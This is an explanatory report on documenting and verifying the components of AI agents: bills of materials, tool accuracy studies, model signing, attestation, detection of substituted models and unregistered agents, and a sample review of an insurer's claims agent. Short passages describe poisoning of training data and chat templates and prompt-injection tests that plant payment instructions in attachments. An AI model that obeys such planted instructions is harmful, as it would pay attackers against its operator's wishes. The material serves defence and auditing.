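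Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects, where it generated 124 fields. They rated 59 percent of the fields as perfect and 32 percent as good, with minor omissions. The remaining 9 percent, or about 11 fields, had substantial gaps or factual errors. Values copied from MLflow and Kaggle were consistently perfect. The language model did well when the code or documentation stated the relevant facts, but it sometimes invented details or lost track of information in long files, which AIGen has to split into overlapping pieces. The model was small, a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably make fewer such mistakes. Even a stronger model could not extract limitations that nobody had written down.

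AIGen also had good data to work from in the test, because Pepe and colleagues had themselves added MLflow to the eight projects. A company whose teams log their training runs haphazardly should expect emptier records. AIGen documents models, so Northmere would still need other methods to document the agent's tools, credentials and prompt.

### What public model pages leave out

Northmere did not train its embedding model, so it has no training logs and must rely on what the publisher disclosed. OWASP's AIBOM generator is designed for this situation. A user enters the name of a model on Hugging Face, and the generator reads the model's page and settings files, writes a CycloneDX record and scores the record's completeness out of 100.

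Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran the generator on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Even these middling scores are generous, because every record earned 20 points for basic fields such as the name of the format and a serial number, which the generator can supply without learning anything about the model. The individual fields are more informative:

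| Information | Share of records that contained it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

Nearly every record had something in the description field, but in all except 211 cases it was a placeholder.

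The generator may have caused some of the gaps. No record contained an intended use, and it is hard to believe that none of the publishers had described one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The low figures for datasets and limitations therefore indicate what an automated record is likely to contain today, and a person who read the same pages might find more. The field-by-field results also omit the parent model, so they do not show how often a model's lineage is missing.

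Publishers who document one thing tend to document others. Among models that cited a research paper, 64.93 percent also named datasets, compared with 35.35 percent of the rest. About 19 percent of models (18,667) had no licence, dataset or paper in their records. An organisation choosing between two similar models could reasonably prefer the one with a paper, because its publisher is more likely to have documented other things the organisation needs to know.

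### Why SBOM tools disagree

Generators for ordinary software have had longer to mature, yet they often produce different lists for the same program. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used six tools to generate 55,444 SBOMs from 3,287 code repositories in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*. The tools' agreement on which packages a program contained averaged between 7.84 and 12.77 percent, depending on the programming language. Fewer than 20 percent of package licences were accurate. The researchers repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools and found the same basic problems. The new versions also agreed poorly with the old ones, so upgrading a generator may change an organisation's inventory even if its software stays the same.

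When tools disagree, their outputs alone do not show which is right. Bhuiyan and colleagues compared four tools on 10,000 repositories, then built reference lists of components for 600 of them, 200 in each of three languages. The table gives each tool's recall, the share of the listed components it found.

| Tool | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57.3% | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 98.4% | 80.3% |
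| Trivy | 32.3% | 54.9% | 26.5% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

No tool was best at everything. Microsoft's tool found nearly every Java component but reported the correct licence for only 8.7 percent of those it identified. Overall, the tools did worst on Python, which many agent frameworks use. Even Microsoft's tool missed a third of the Python components, and more than half of the Python entries it listed were not in the reference.

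Wrong or missing version numbers also make it harder to check an inventory for known flaws. Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a database of known flaws for version 77.0.3 of setuptools, a common Python package, and got two results. Without the version number, the search returned six, and someone would have to work out which applied. GitHub's tool gave the correct version for only 21.6 percent of the Python components it identified.

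Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what belongs in an SBOM. Prado and colleagues found that Syft listed only 43.78 percent of JavaScript packages but 100 percent of Rust packages. The main reason was that, for many JavaScript projects, Syft leaves out packages used only to write and test the program. In one project it listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the software and none of the 4,930 development packages. Someone checking a finished product may prefer the shorter list, but someone worried about an attack on the developers' own machines needs the longer one. Trivy is also designed to leave out development packages, but a bug causes it to include some of their dependencies.

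Tools also use different names for the same package. When a project uses a modified version of react-dom under the original's name, cdxgen and Trivy list it as react-dom, while Syft lists the modified package's own name. Prado and colleagues corrected for such differences before calculating coverage. A company merging SBOMs from several suppliers would have to do the same, or it would count one package as two.

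Test results therefore depend heavily on the conditions. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that Syft and Trivy matched the reference lists completely when they had lockfiles to read. Prado and colleagues got different results, probably because the two studies counted different packages. In an older comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues, cited in *Software Dark Matter*, nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. A buyer has reason to ask a supplier which tool it used, whether a lockfile was present and which kinds of dependency the list covers. The supplier can fix all three before the next release with little effort.

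### How gaps multiply along a chain

An inventory that is 90 percent complete sounds good, but agents have long dependency chains, and a reader may need every link. Return to the customer support agent, whose scheduling component uses a time-zone library, which uses a library for reading text files. If the text library depends on one more package, the chain from the agent to that package has four links. Let *c* be the probability that the inventory records any one link, and *k* the number of links. If the gaps occur independently, then:

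Probability that the whole chain is recorded = *c*^*k*

With *c* = 0.9 and *k* = 4, the result is 0.656, or about 66 percent, so about a third of such chains would have a break. Over ten links, the figure falls to 35 percent. Raising *c* to 0.99 increases it to 96 percent for four links and 90 percent for ten, so small improvements in recording each link help most in deep chains.

Gaps in real inventories are not fully independent. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that when GitHub's tool cannot determine a component's version, it omits everything beneath that component, so one missing version can remove a whole branch. Only 29.9 percent of the Python projects and 41.4 percent of the Java projects had versions for all their top-level dependencies, so in most projects at least one branch could be missing.

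Such clustering makes the formula underestimate the number of intact chains. In the extreme case, where every gap fell in the same tenth of chains, 90 percent would be intact whatever their length. The Hugging Face records show mild clustering. Licences and datasets both appear in 32.2 percent of records, compared with the 28.8 percent expected if they went missing independently. Independence is a better assumption when different companies record different links, as when an agent's owner, a tool vendor and a model developer each write their own inventory.

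An inventory can still list a component when the chain of dependencies leading to it is broken. In one project, Trivy left out a development package but listed the package it depended on as a direct dependency of the main program. A reader searching for the lower package would find it, but would not learn which component had brought it in, and so would not know whose update to wait for.

### Agents that nobody registered

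All these methods work only if somebody knows the agent exists. An employee can write a working agent in a few dozen lines of Python, connect it to a model through a personal account and give it access to everything on a work laptop. Security specialists call such unapproved use "shadow AI". No build process records these agents, so an organization can inventory them only by searching for them.

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a program that scans Windows computers for signs of agents (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). It looks for known products, configuration files that list MCP servers, and programs that both connect to a model provider and run commands on the machine. The combination matters because an agent can behave exactly like ordinary software. When they ran the same scripts connected first to a model provider and then to a harmless service, such as an index of Python packages,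 simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged both.

Agent Detector's developers tested it on 12 small agents they had written and nine harmless programs, running each five times. It found all 12 agents in most runs and raised no false alarms. However, an earlier version had wrongly flagged one of the nine programs, and the developers had since changed the rule responsible, so that program was no longer a fair test. They ran the tests on a single workstation and describe the evaluation as too small to rank detectors.

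Agent Detector's biggest weakness is timing. It is meant to run once an hour, and it missed an agent that ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. An agent that connected to its model only occasionally appeared in 15 of 40 scans. Agent Detector can also miss an agent with a constant connection. Several model providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so it identifies those providers from the computer's temporary record of recent address look-ups, which in the tests was gone within five minutes. It could not detect agents inside a Linux environment on the same laptop, or an agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary. It also cannot find agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, because they leave no trace on the laptop.

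Good figures for the number of unapproved agents are scarce, and neither of the two studies described here estimates it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne with 48,000 respondents, in which 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use. That study covers AI in general, and most of the use it measured may have been ordinary chatbots. A 2026 report from the security company Snyk is more relevant. It covers nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. But Snyk sells security products for such environments, its sample consists of developers, and the installed servers may have been approved.

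The number could grow quickly if agents create other agents. Canale and Soulis model the stock of unapproved scripts, tools and agents in a company as follows:

Next month's stock = (1 − *d* + *r*) × this month's stock + new items from staff

Here *d* is the share of items that the company retires each month, and *r* is the number of new items that each existing item creates, on average, without human help. If *r* is greater than *d*, the stock grows exponentially. In their illustration *r* is 0.10, so the stock keeps growing at a company that retires 5 percent a month but stabilizes at ten items per employee at one that retires 15 percent. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *r*, and the model leaves out limits such as computing budgets. It still shows why finding agents matters, because a company cannot deliberately retire an item it has not found.

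Discovery only starts an inventory entry. Agent Detector is designed not to read the content of an agent's work, so it can report that a program on a certain laptop is connecting to a certain provider, but not what the program's prompt contains or which customer records it has used. Somebody has to ask the employee who set it up for those details. Agent Detector makes that conversation easier to start because it never blocks an agent, and instead shows the user a notice about company policy that they have to acknowledge.

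## Checking that the inventory matches the deployed system

Northmere's record contains hashes of its embedding model, policy-lookup server and prompt, and of its repair-price supplier's tool descriptions. An engineer can recompute each hash from the running agent and compare it with the record. A mismatch is a sign of drift, meaning that the running system no longer matches the recorded one. Engineers can't check the hosted language model this way because Northmere has no file to hash.

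A matching hash shows only that the file is the one whose hash somebody recorded. If an attacker replaced both the file and its recorded hash, the new file would pass the check, so Northmere also needs to know who vouched for the hash.

### Hashes, signatures and provenance

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Comparing hashes shows whether two files differ but not by how much, so a model with one altered number fails the check in the same way as an entirely different model.

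A digital signature ties a hash to a signer, who has a private key and publishes a matching public key. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signing program computes the content's hash, a short string, and signs it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

The recipient still has to find out who owns the public key. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets developers sign without managing long-lived keys. A developer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties a temporary key to that account. It also records the signature in a public log. The recipient then checks that the certificate names the account they expect, such as the publisher's official one.

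Signers can also vouch for how they made a component by issuing a provenance attestation, a signed statement of the steps that produced it. in-toto is a framework for writing and checking these statements. Each in-toto record lists the hashes of a step's input and output files. For a model, it might show that a training job used a certain dataset and script to produce certain weights. A separate signed plan lists the required steps and who may carry them out. If a file's hash when it enters a step differs from its hash when it left the previous one, somebody changed the file in between.

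SLSA, a set of maturity levels for software production, indicates how far to trust a provenance record. Its first build level only requires the producer to supply a record. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing keys out of reach of the people whose software it builds. A developer who controls both the build and the signing key could write a false record, so a record at the third level is much stronger evidence than one at the first.

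### Verifying a downloaded model

A signature on just one of a downloaded model's files protects little. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025), covers the whole folder with one signature. If the publisher of Northmere's embedding model used it with Sigstore, a careful verification would go as follows:

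1. The publisher's signing tool hashes every file, including the weights and settings, and lists the results in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest and releases the signature as a separate file. NVIDIA does this just before it adds a model to its NGC catalogue.
2. Northmere downloads the snapshot named in its inventory, together with the signature file.
3. An engineer runs the verification command and enters the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it. The engineer should get these details from somewhere other than the download page, which an attacker might control.
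4. The tool checks the signature. It rejects the model if a different identity signed the manifest or if anyone has altered the manifest since.
5. The tool hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. A changed or missing file causes a rejection. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option to ignore extra files, which Northmere should leave off, because an added Python file could run when the model loads.
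6. The engineer compares the weights with the hash in Northmere's inventory. A newer version from the same publisher would pass the signature check but fail here.
7. Northmere loads that same copy from storage that other programs cannot change.

Few organisations have automated these steps. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), producers have begun to sign models, but enforcing signature checks at download is still manual. One add-on for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, verifies a model before the program that uses it starts, but only if an administrator has remembered to label that program.

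Publishers also leave gaps when they sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that wrap a user's text before it reaches the model. People on open model-sharing sites often edit these templates after signing, so the signature does not cover them. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but publishers on those sites rarely do this.

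Compressing a model causes a related problem, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls a "verifiability gap". The original developer's signature does not match the compressed copy. Whoever compressed the model can sign the new copy, but the buyer must then trust them as well as the original developer. Comparing the hashes of the two models cannot show that one came from the other.

### What a valid signature leaves open

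A malicious publisher can sign a malicious model, and every step above will still succeed. The signature does identify the account responsible, which helps if the account belongs to a known company but much less if the account is new.

Someone who steals a publisher's private key, or gains access to the account the publisher signs with, can also produce valid signatures. Sigstore's public log lets the publisher notice signatures it did not make, if someone monitors the log. Northmere's comparison with its own inventory also offers some protection, because a model signed by the thief would not match a hash recorded before the theft.

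Signing also does not remove anything harmful that a model learned beforehand, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid signature. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, points out that Sigstore protects model files at rest but does not cover the origin of the training data or the model's later outputs.

### Carrying evidence from training to deployment

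One company may prepare a dataset, another may train a model on it and a third may run the model. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose a Trusted AI Bill of Materials, in which each company signs a versioned record of its own part and links it to the signed records of the components it used. For the insurer's embedding model, a data supplier would sign the dataset's hash, and the developer would sign the training code, settings and weights and link them to the dataset. Northmere would then sign a record of its running system that links to the weights. An auditor could follow these links back to the data without access to the other companies' computers.

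Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM's features with those of model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX in four use cases, without running experiments. One use case is detecting poisoned training data, but TAIBOM's claimed advantage there is limited. A hash can reveal that someone tampered with a dataset after its supplier signed it, but not that the data was poisoned before signing.

TAIBOM acknowledges that "trusted" does not mean secure, since the scheme depends on honest data suppliers and well-protected signing systems. It has no procedure for withdrawing signed statements when a component is found to be compromised. For very large datasets, it suggests signing hashes of only a sample of the data, which saves time but weakens the check. If the sample is a random 1 percent of blocks, a change to a single block has a 99 percent chance of going undetected.

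TAIBOM relies on each company to describe its own work truthfully. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) instead has an independent platform train the model and write the record. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but cannot run any code of their own. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment and hashes the inputs and outputs. It then signs an in-toto record and a CycloneDX inventory, which anyone can check with the platform's public key.

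Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds in their tests, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3 percent of the total time for the shortest job and 0.2 percent for the longest. The longer jobs repeated the training more times without making the files larger, so the timings are little help in estimating how long it would take to hash a model of several hundred gigabytes.

The security evidence is weaker. Vandendriessche and colleagues write that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes, but they base this on reasoning through types of attack and do not report how many attempted changes it caught. They accept that poisoned data in a valid format would pass, and that a stolen signing key would undermine the records. The platform currently signs everything with a single key. It also supports only a few kinds of TensorFlow model, so it could not have trained Northmere's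 language model. They present it as a proof of concept, and its main lesson is that a platform has to restrict what developers can do if its records of training are to be trusted.

### Models behind a provider's interface

Northmere's entry for its hosted language model repeats what the provider told Northmere. Some interfaces return a "system fingerprint" with each response, but this is a label chosen by the provider, not a hash. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that the same fingerprint sometimes appeared under different model names, so it does not reliably identify a model.

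A provider could make a more formal promise. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a "route receipt" for each request, with fields for the model, the time and whether the provider used a fallback. *AEX* (2026) proposes attestations that also cover intermediaries, which may rewrite a prompt or edit a response before it reaches the customer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) objects that a signed receipt comes from the party the customer wants to check. This objection is correct, and it also applies to the provider certificate that Chu suggests for agent inventories. A signed receipt would still give the customer evidence in a dispute, and one signed by the model's developer could also expose a dishonest reseller.

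Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the provider. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer whose chip can sign a report of the software it started. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the private key is built in during manufacture and never exposed to software. A verification service checks the chip's report and measurements from the main processor against known good values. *Attestable Audit* (2026) shows how to extend this to a secret model. The provider runs open-source server software that hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the result in the signed report. The customer can inspect the server's code, and so can trust the hash without seeing the weights.

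Northmere still needs something to compare the hash with. An independent auditor could test the model and publish the results alongside the hash, as *Attestable Audit* proposes. Northmere could also save the hash from the day it approved the model and check that later reports contain the same one.

Few customers can get such a report today. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the model interfaces from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered one, although the necessary hardware was already in commercial use. It estimated that providers could comply if a regulator required attestation within two or three years. Anthropic has published a design for such a system in its *Confidential Inference Paper*. Microsoft has gone further with its Azure confidential inference service, which publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt,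 according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Attackers with physical access can defeat the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which a device placed between a computer and its memory chips helps extract secrets. Both exploit memory encryption that turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time. Fixing this requires new processors, and *TEE Anchor* considers waiting for them unrealistic. Physical attacks matter more here than in most uses of the technology because the provider or its cloud host has physical access to the machines the customer wants to check.

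A cryptographic proof of the computation would avoid dependence on a chip maker, but it is too slow for routine use. *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system its developers knew of takes about 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as ordinary serving software takes to process the prompt. The proof also covers a simplified version of the model's arithmetic. If the real model gives a slightly different answer, an honest provider cannot produce a valid proof. *From Models to Services* (November 2026) still listed efficient verification of a closed model's identity as an open problem.

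### Detecting a substituted model

A customer can also look for signs of substitution in the responses. The concern is mostly that a provider or reseller will charge for an expensive model and save money by running a cheaper one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) formalized the problem in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and examined hard cases, such as compressed models and providers that use the cheaper model for only some responses.

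*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 model interfaces from three unofficial resellers using LLMmap, a tool that matches responses to the patterns of known models. Eleven of the 24 (45.83 percent) appeared to be running a different model from the one advertised. At two of the resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download.

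In four of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap matched the model to a larger or newer relative of the advertised one. These don't look like cost-cutting and might reflect careless routing or errors by LLMmap. The resellers operated outside official channels, so the figure is weak evidence about companies that buy directly from a model's developer.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of LLMmap and another method, Model Equality Testing (MET), on services whose models they knew. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), presents a newer method called distributional fingerprint auditing (DFA). Another newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), comes from the company TokenRhythm Technologies.

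| Method | What the tester needs | Share of requests substituted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Patterns of known models | All | Caught 95% of substitutions; 3% false alarms |
| MET | Responses from the official service | All | Caught 81.3%; 4.7% false alarms |
| DFA | Responses from the official service | All | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models |
| API-TAIL | A local copy of the advertised model | 10% | Median detection rate of 99% across 16 settings; at most 6.9% false alarms |

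The results come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the methods. DFA relies on the fact that models have habits even when asked to choose at random. It asks five simple questions, such as which number to pick from a list, 50 times each. For each question it calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the service behaved like the official one. It then combines the *J* p-values:

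*T* = (1/*J*) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − *p*ⱼ)]

Combined *p* = 0.5 − arctan(*T*)/π

Suppose four questions reveal nothing, with *p* = 0.5, and the fifth gives *p* = 0.001. The combined value is 0.005, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so DFA raises an alarm. A simple average would be 0.4 and would miss the fifth answer. For the four models whose costs Miao and colleagues estimated, an audit cost less than five US cents, and the one-off collection of 5,000 official responses beforehand cost at most 96 cents.

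DFA detects changes in behaviour, and a different model is only one possible cause. When Miao and colleagues kept the right model but made large changes to its settings or instructions, DFA flagged GPT-6 Sol every time. After minor changes, it still flagged Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31 percent of audits. Northmere would have to collect its reference responses with the same settings it uses in the audit, and it should investigate an alarm before accusing anyone.

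A provider that replaces only one response in ten is harder to catch, and API-TAIL is designed for this case. It uses a local copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each response is:

*z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

API-TAIL first adjusts for the provider's temperature, a setting that controls how random responses are, because even an honest provider's choice of temperature would shift the whole batch. It then counts the responses with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. An audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes of computing, and costs less than 16 cents in interface charges. The false-alarm figure comes from 26 real services that appeared to be honest.

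Despite the median result, API-TAIL sometimes failed completely. Under typical user settings, it detected no substitutions when Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, replaced the newer Qwen3.8-27B in 10 percent of responses. When the older model supplied a quarter of the responses, API-TAIL detected only 7 percent of substitutions. When another provider served the same older model, it detected 69 percent of substitutions at the 10 percent level. A clean result therefore does not rule out substitution, especially by a model closely related to the advertised one.

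A dishonest provider might also recognise the test and send those requests to the real model. DFA's repeated questions about random choices would be fairly easy to spot. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to avoid recognisable patterns, but it too requires a local copy of the model. API-TAIL's developers found that an adapted version of this method caught none of the 10 percent substitutions in their main short-response tests.

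Confirming a model's identity does not guarantee its quality either. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its score on medical exam questions fell from 83.82 percent on the official service to about 37 percent. They suspect the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning time. Northmere should therefore also test the hosted model on past claims with known outcomes.

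If Northmere buys directly from the model's developer, it has neither a local copy nor an independent official service to compare with, but it can still watch for changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes B3IT, a method that looks for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next words. A small change to the model can make one word clearly more likely, so repeating these prompts reveals changes, at about one-thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that sees only the output. The paper reports tests on 131 interfaces from 34 providers. If B3IT showed that the hosted model had changed since the date in the inventory, Northmere could ask the provider why and retest the agent before letting it pay more claims.

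## Using an inventory to decide what to trust

After Northmere has compared its record with the running agent, someone still has to decide whether the agent may pay claims. CISA and its partners say that an SBOM alone is only data, and that organisations have to analyse it alongside other sources, such as security advisories and their own lists of approved and forbidden software.

### From a record to a decision

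A reviewer could work through five steps:

1. Confirm that the record describes this system. A record of version 3.1 of the claims agent cannot support a decision about version 3.2, even if its signature is valid.
2. Look up each component in databases of known flaws, using a package URL or a similar identifier where there is one. For each match, find out whether the supplier has said that the flaw affects its product.
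3. Compare the components, their producers and their licences with the approved and forbidden lists.
4. Go through the known unknowns. For each one, work out how much harm a bad answer could do and who could supply the answer.
5. Accept each component, restrict it, ask for more evidence or refuse it. Write down the reason, and which changes would reopen the decision.

Software can do most of the second and third steps. Some entries on a forbidden list come from the law. For example, Friedman and Leiserson point out that Congress has required government contractors to certify that they use no hardware components from three Chinese companies. Other entries come from policy, and an approved supplier can lose its status, as Anthropic did at the Pentagon. The reviewer should therefore repeat the third step whenever a list changes, even if the agent hasn't changed.

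Checking components against an approved list also catches some that flaw databases miss. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) describes how AI coding tools sometimes invent package names, which attackers then register and wait for someone to install. A malicious package that appeared last week probably has no entry in a flaw database, but the check would still catch it because it isn't on the approved list.

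The fourth step needs the most judgement, because two gaps that look alike in the record can matter to very different degrees. Northmere does not know which version of an earlier model its embedding model came from, or what daily limit its bank applies to the agent's payments. A simple calculation shows why the second gap is more urgent:

Largest loss = highest single payment × payments made before someone intervenes

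If an attacker took control of the agent and it made 40 payments of €5,000 before anyone noticed, Northmere would lose €200,000. Limiting the credential to €500 per payment would reduce the loss to €20,000, and adding a daily limit of €10,000 at the bank would halve that, provided someone noticed the same day. Northmere can set these limits without learning anything more about the model, which is often quicker than waiting for a supplier to answer questions.

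### What a VEX statement adds

Some matches in the second step will be harmless, and a supplier can say so in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement. This is a machine-readable notice that gives a product one of four statuses for a particular flaw.

| Status | The supplier's claim | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Nobody can exploit the flaw in this product, for a stated reason | Check that the reason holds for the way the agent uses the product |
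| Affected | The flaw puts users of this product at risk | Install a fix, or restrict the component until there is one |
| Fixed | This version contains a fix | Confirm that the agent is running this version |
| Under investigation | The supplier does not know yet | Treat it as a known unknown and set a deadline |

Suppose the SBOM for Northmere's policy-lookup server lists a library with a flaw in how it opens compressed files. The supplier's VEX statement gives the status "not affected", because the server never opens such files. Northmere can test that claim because it has its own copy of the server, but it would have to take the supplier's word for a similar claim about the remote repair-price server. CISA and its partners say VEX saves effort when the statement comes from a trusted source, but a supplier that wants to avoid an urgent repair has a reason to report "not affected".

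VEX cannot make up for an incomplete SBOM. As Trent notes, if flawed code never appeared in the SBOM, there will be no VEX statement about it. His example is an AI coding tool that copies a faulty function from an old library and rewords it, reproducing the flaw without the library's name.

Agents also weaken one of the usual reasons for the "not affected" status, which is that the product never runs the faulty code. To say this, a supplier must know in advance what the product will run. An agent that can write and execute its own programs may be able to call any library installed beside it, including one that the supplier's own code never uses. Northmere's agent cannot run code, so the supplier's reasoning holds. The buyer of a coding agent should ask whether the supplier considered that the agent might call the faulty code itself.

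A search of flaw databases will miss some of agents' most serious weaknesses, because these databases mostly describe defects in particular versions of software. For example, a model's tendency to follow instructions hidden in a customer's letter usually has no entry, so there is no listed flaw for a VEX statement to address.

### Decisions for the claims agent

Northmere's reviewer might reach these decisions:

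| Component | What the reviewer found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Approved supplier; training data and lineage withheld | Accept for reading claims and proposing payments |
| Embedding model | Hash matches; sources of training data unknown | Accept for searching documents |
| Document store | Nobody can establish who wrote every attachment | Restrict: no payment on the strength of an attachment alone |
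| Policy-lookup server | One flaw, "not affected"; dependencies of one library unknown | Accept after scanning the local copy for the missing dependencies |
| Repair-price server | Version and dependencies withheld; receives customers' photographs | Ask for an SBOM or an independent assessment; until then, remove names and addresses from what it receives |
| System prompt | Northmere wrote it; contains the €500 approval rule | Accept the wording, but do not rely on it to enforce the limit |
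| Payment credential | Allows €5,000 at a time; daily limit unknown | Refuse in its present form; issue one limited to €500 |

The reviewer accepts the hosted model even though its record has larger gaps than the repair-price server's. The model's supplier is likely to regard the missing details as trade secrets, so asking again would probably achieve little, and Northmere can test the model's work on old claims. The repair-price supplier is smaller and wants its contract renewed, so it is more likely to agree to a request.

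The only component refused has no software flaw. With the new credential, a payment above €500 would fail unless an employee made it from a separate account.

### Why acceptable parts do not make an acceptable agent

It would be easy to read the finished table as a verdict on the whole agent. The reasoning would run as follows:

1. The record is accurate and complete.
2. Each component in it is acceptable.
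3. Therefore, the agent is acceptable.

Northmere cannot be sure of the first premise, because generators miss components and a hosted model can change without notice. The second premise depends on how each component is used. The reviewer accepted the embedding model for searching documents, but would need better evidence before letting it decide which claims look fraudulent.

The conclusion does not follow even if both premises are true. Two versions of the claims agent could have identical component lists, but in one the payment service rejects unapproved payments above €500, and in the other that check is switched off. Only the first version is safe to use, and a reviewer who sees only the lists cannot tell which version that is.

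The argument also depends on the premise that these components, connected in this way and with this authority, form an acceptable agent. Northmere has to support that premise with evidence from elsewhere.

Some of that evidence concerns the connections. The record shows a possible path from customers' attachments to the payment account, so an engineer would have to trace how text in an attachment can influence a payment and identify the checks that could stop it. The engineer would also need to examine the accounts' actual permissions, which may differ from those in the record.

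Northmere also needs to test the assembled agent, for example by planting instructions to pay in otherwise ordinary attachments. If the agent resists all of *n* independent attempts, a standard approximation gives an upper limit for its failure rate, with 95 percent confidence:

Highest likely failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a successful attack, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1 percent, so someone who sent 500 similar letters might still succeed five times. This estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a real attacker will look for one that the testers did not think of.

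Ordinary programs have this problem too, since two libraries that are each secure can be insecure together. But a conventional program's code largely fixes how its parts interact, and a reviewer can read it. In an agent, the model chooses many of the interactions as it works. Friedman and Leiserson accept that an AIBOM cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a given moment. Dmitry Raidman, who built an AIBOM generator at Cybeats, made a similar point in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*. He thought the G7 list covered 80 to 90 percent of what buyers need but did not adequately cover what happens while a system runs.

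### The case for disclosure

Northmere could make these decisions only because its suppliers disclosed information to it. Friedman and Leiserson's economic argument for disclosure is that sellers know far more than buyers about the quality of AI components, and that this discourages good work.

Suppose buyers would pay €100,000 a year for a model built on carefully sourced data and €60,000 for one built carelessly. If the two kinds are equally common, buyers who cannot tell them apart will offer about €80,000 for either. A careful supplier with costs of €90,000 then loses money and may leave the market, while the careless ones stay. A credible inventory lets the careful supplier show buyers that its data was carefully sourced.

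Once some suppliers disclose, buyers may start to read silence as a bad sign, which pressures the rest to disclose too. This pressure is weaker where buyers have few alternatives. Only three families of models are behind most prominent agents, so a customer who dislikes one developer's silence may find that the other two disclose just as little.

Suppliers most often object that an inventory could reveal trade secrets. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software industry group SAFECode, says companies may withhold details of training data to protect intellectual property or people's privacy. For a closed model, the inventory may contain little more than the vendor's name, the version and a hash. Ngo suggests redacting private components and using encryption and signed attestations. For example, a European company worried about privacy could ask for a certificate or an outside assessment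 showing that the training data meets certain rules, instead of a list of datasets.

This is a reasonable compromise, but an attestation covers only what somebody asked about. If researchers later find that attackers have poisoned a popular public dataset, a buyer with a list of datasets can search it for that one, while a buyer with only a privacy certificate has to ask the supplier.

A second worry is that inventories help attackers. The extra help is small for software that customers install, because an attacker can buy a copy and scan it. But outsiders have no copy of a hosted agent, so a list of its tools and permissions could show them which component to attack to reach the payment account.

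When the US Commerce Department wrote rules on connected vehicles, it first proposed that vehicle makers and importers of certain hardware file an SBOM or a hardware inventory every year, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). After comments about how sensitive the information was, it asked them instead to certify that they had examined their supply chains and to keep supporting documents available on request. CISA and its partners likewise allow suppliers to restrict who sees an SBOM, as long as authorised customers can still load it into their security tools. For an agent, it makes sense to share the list of libraries fairly widely and the details of its authority with very few people.

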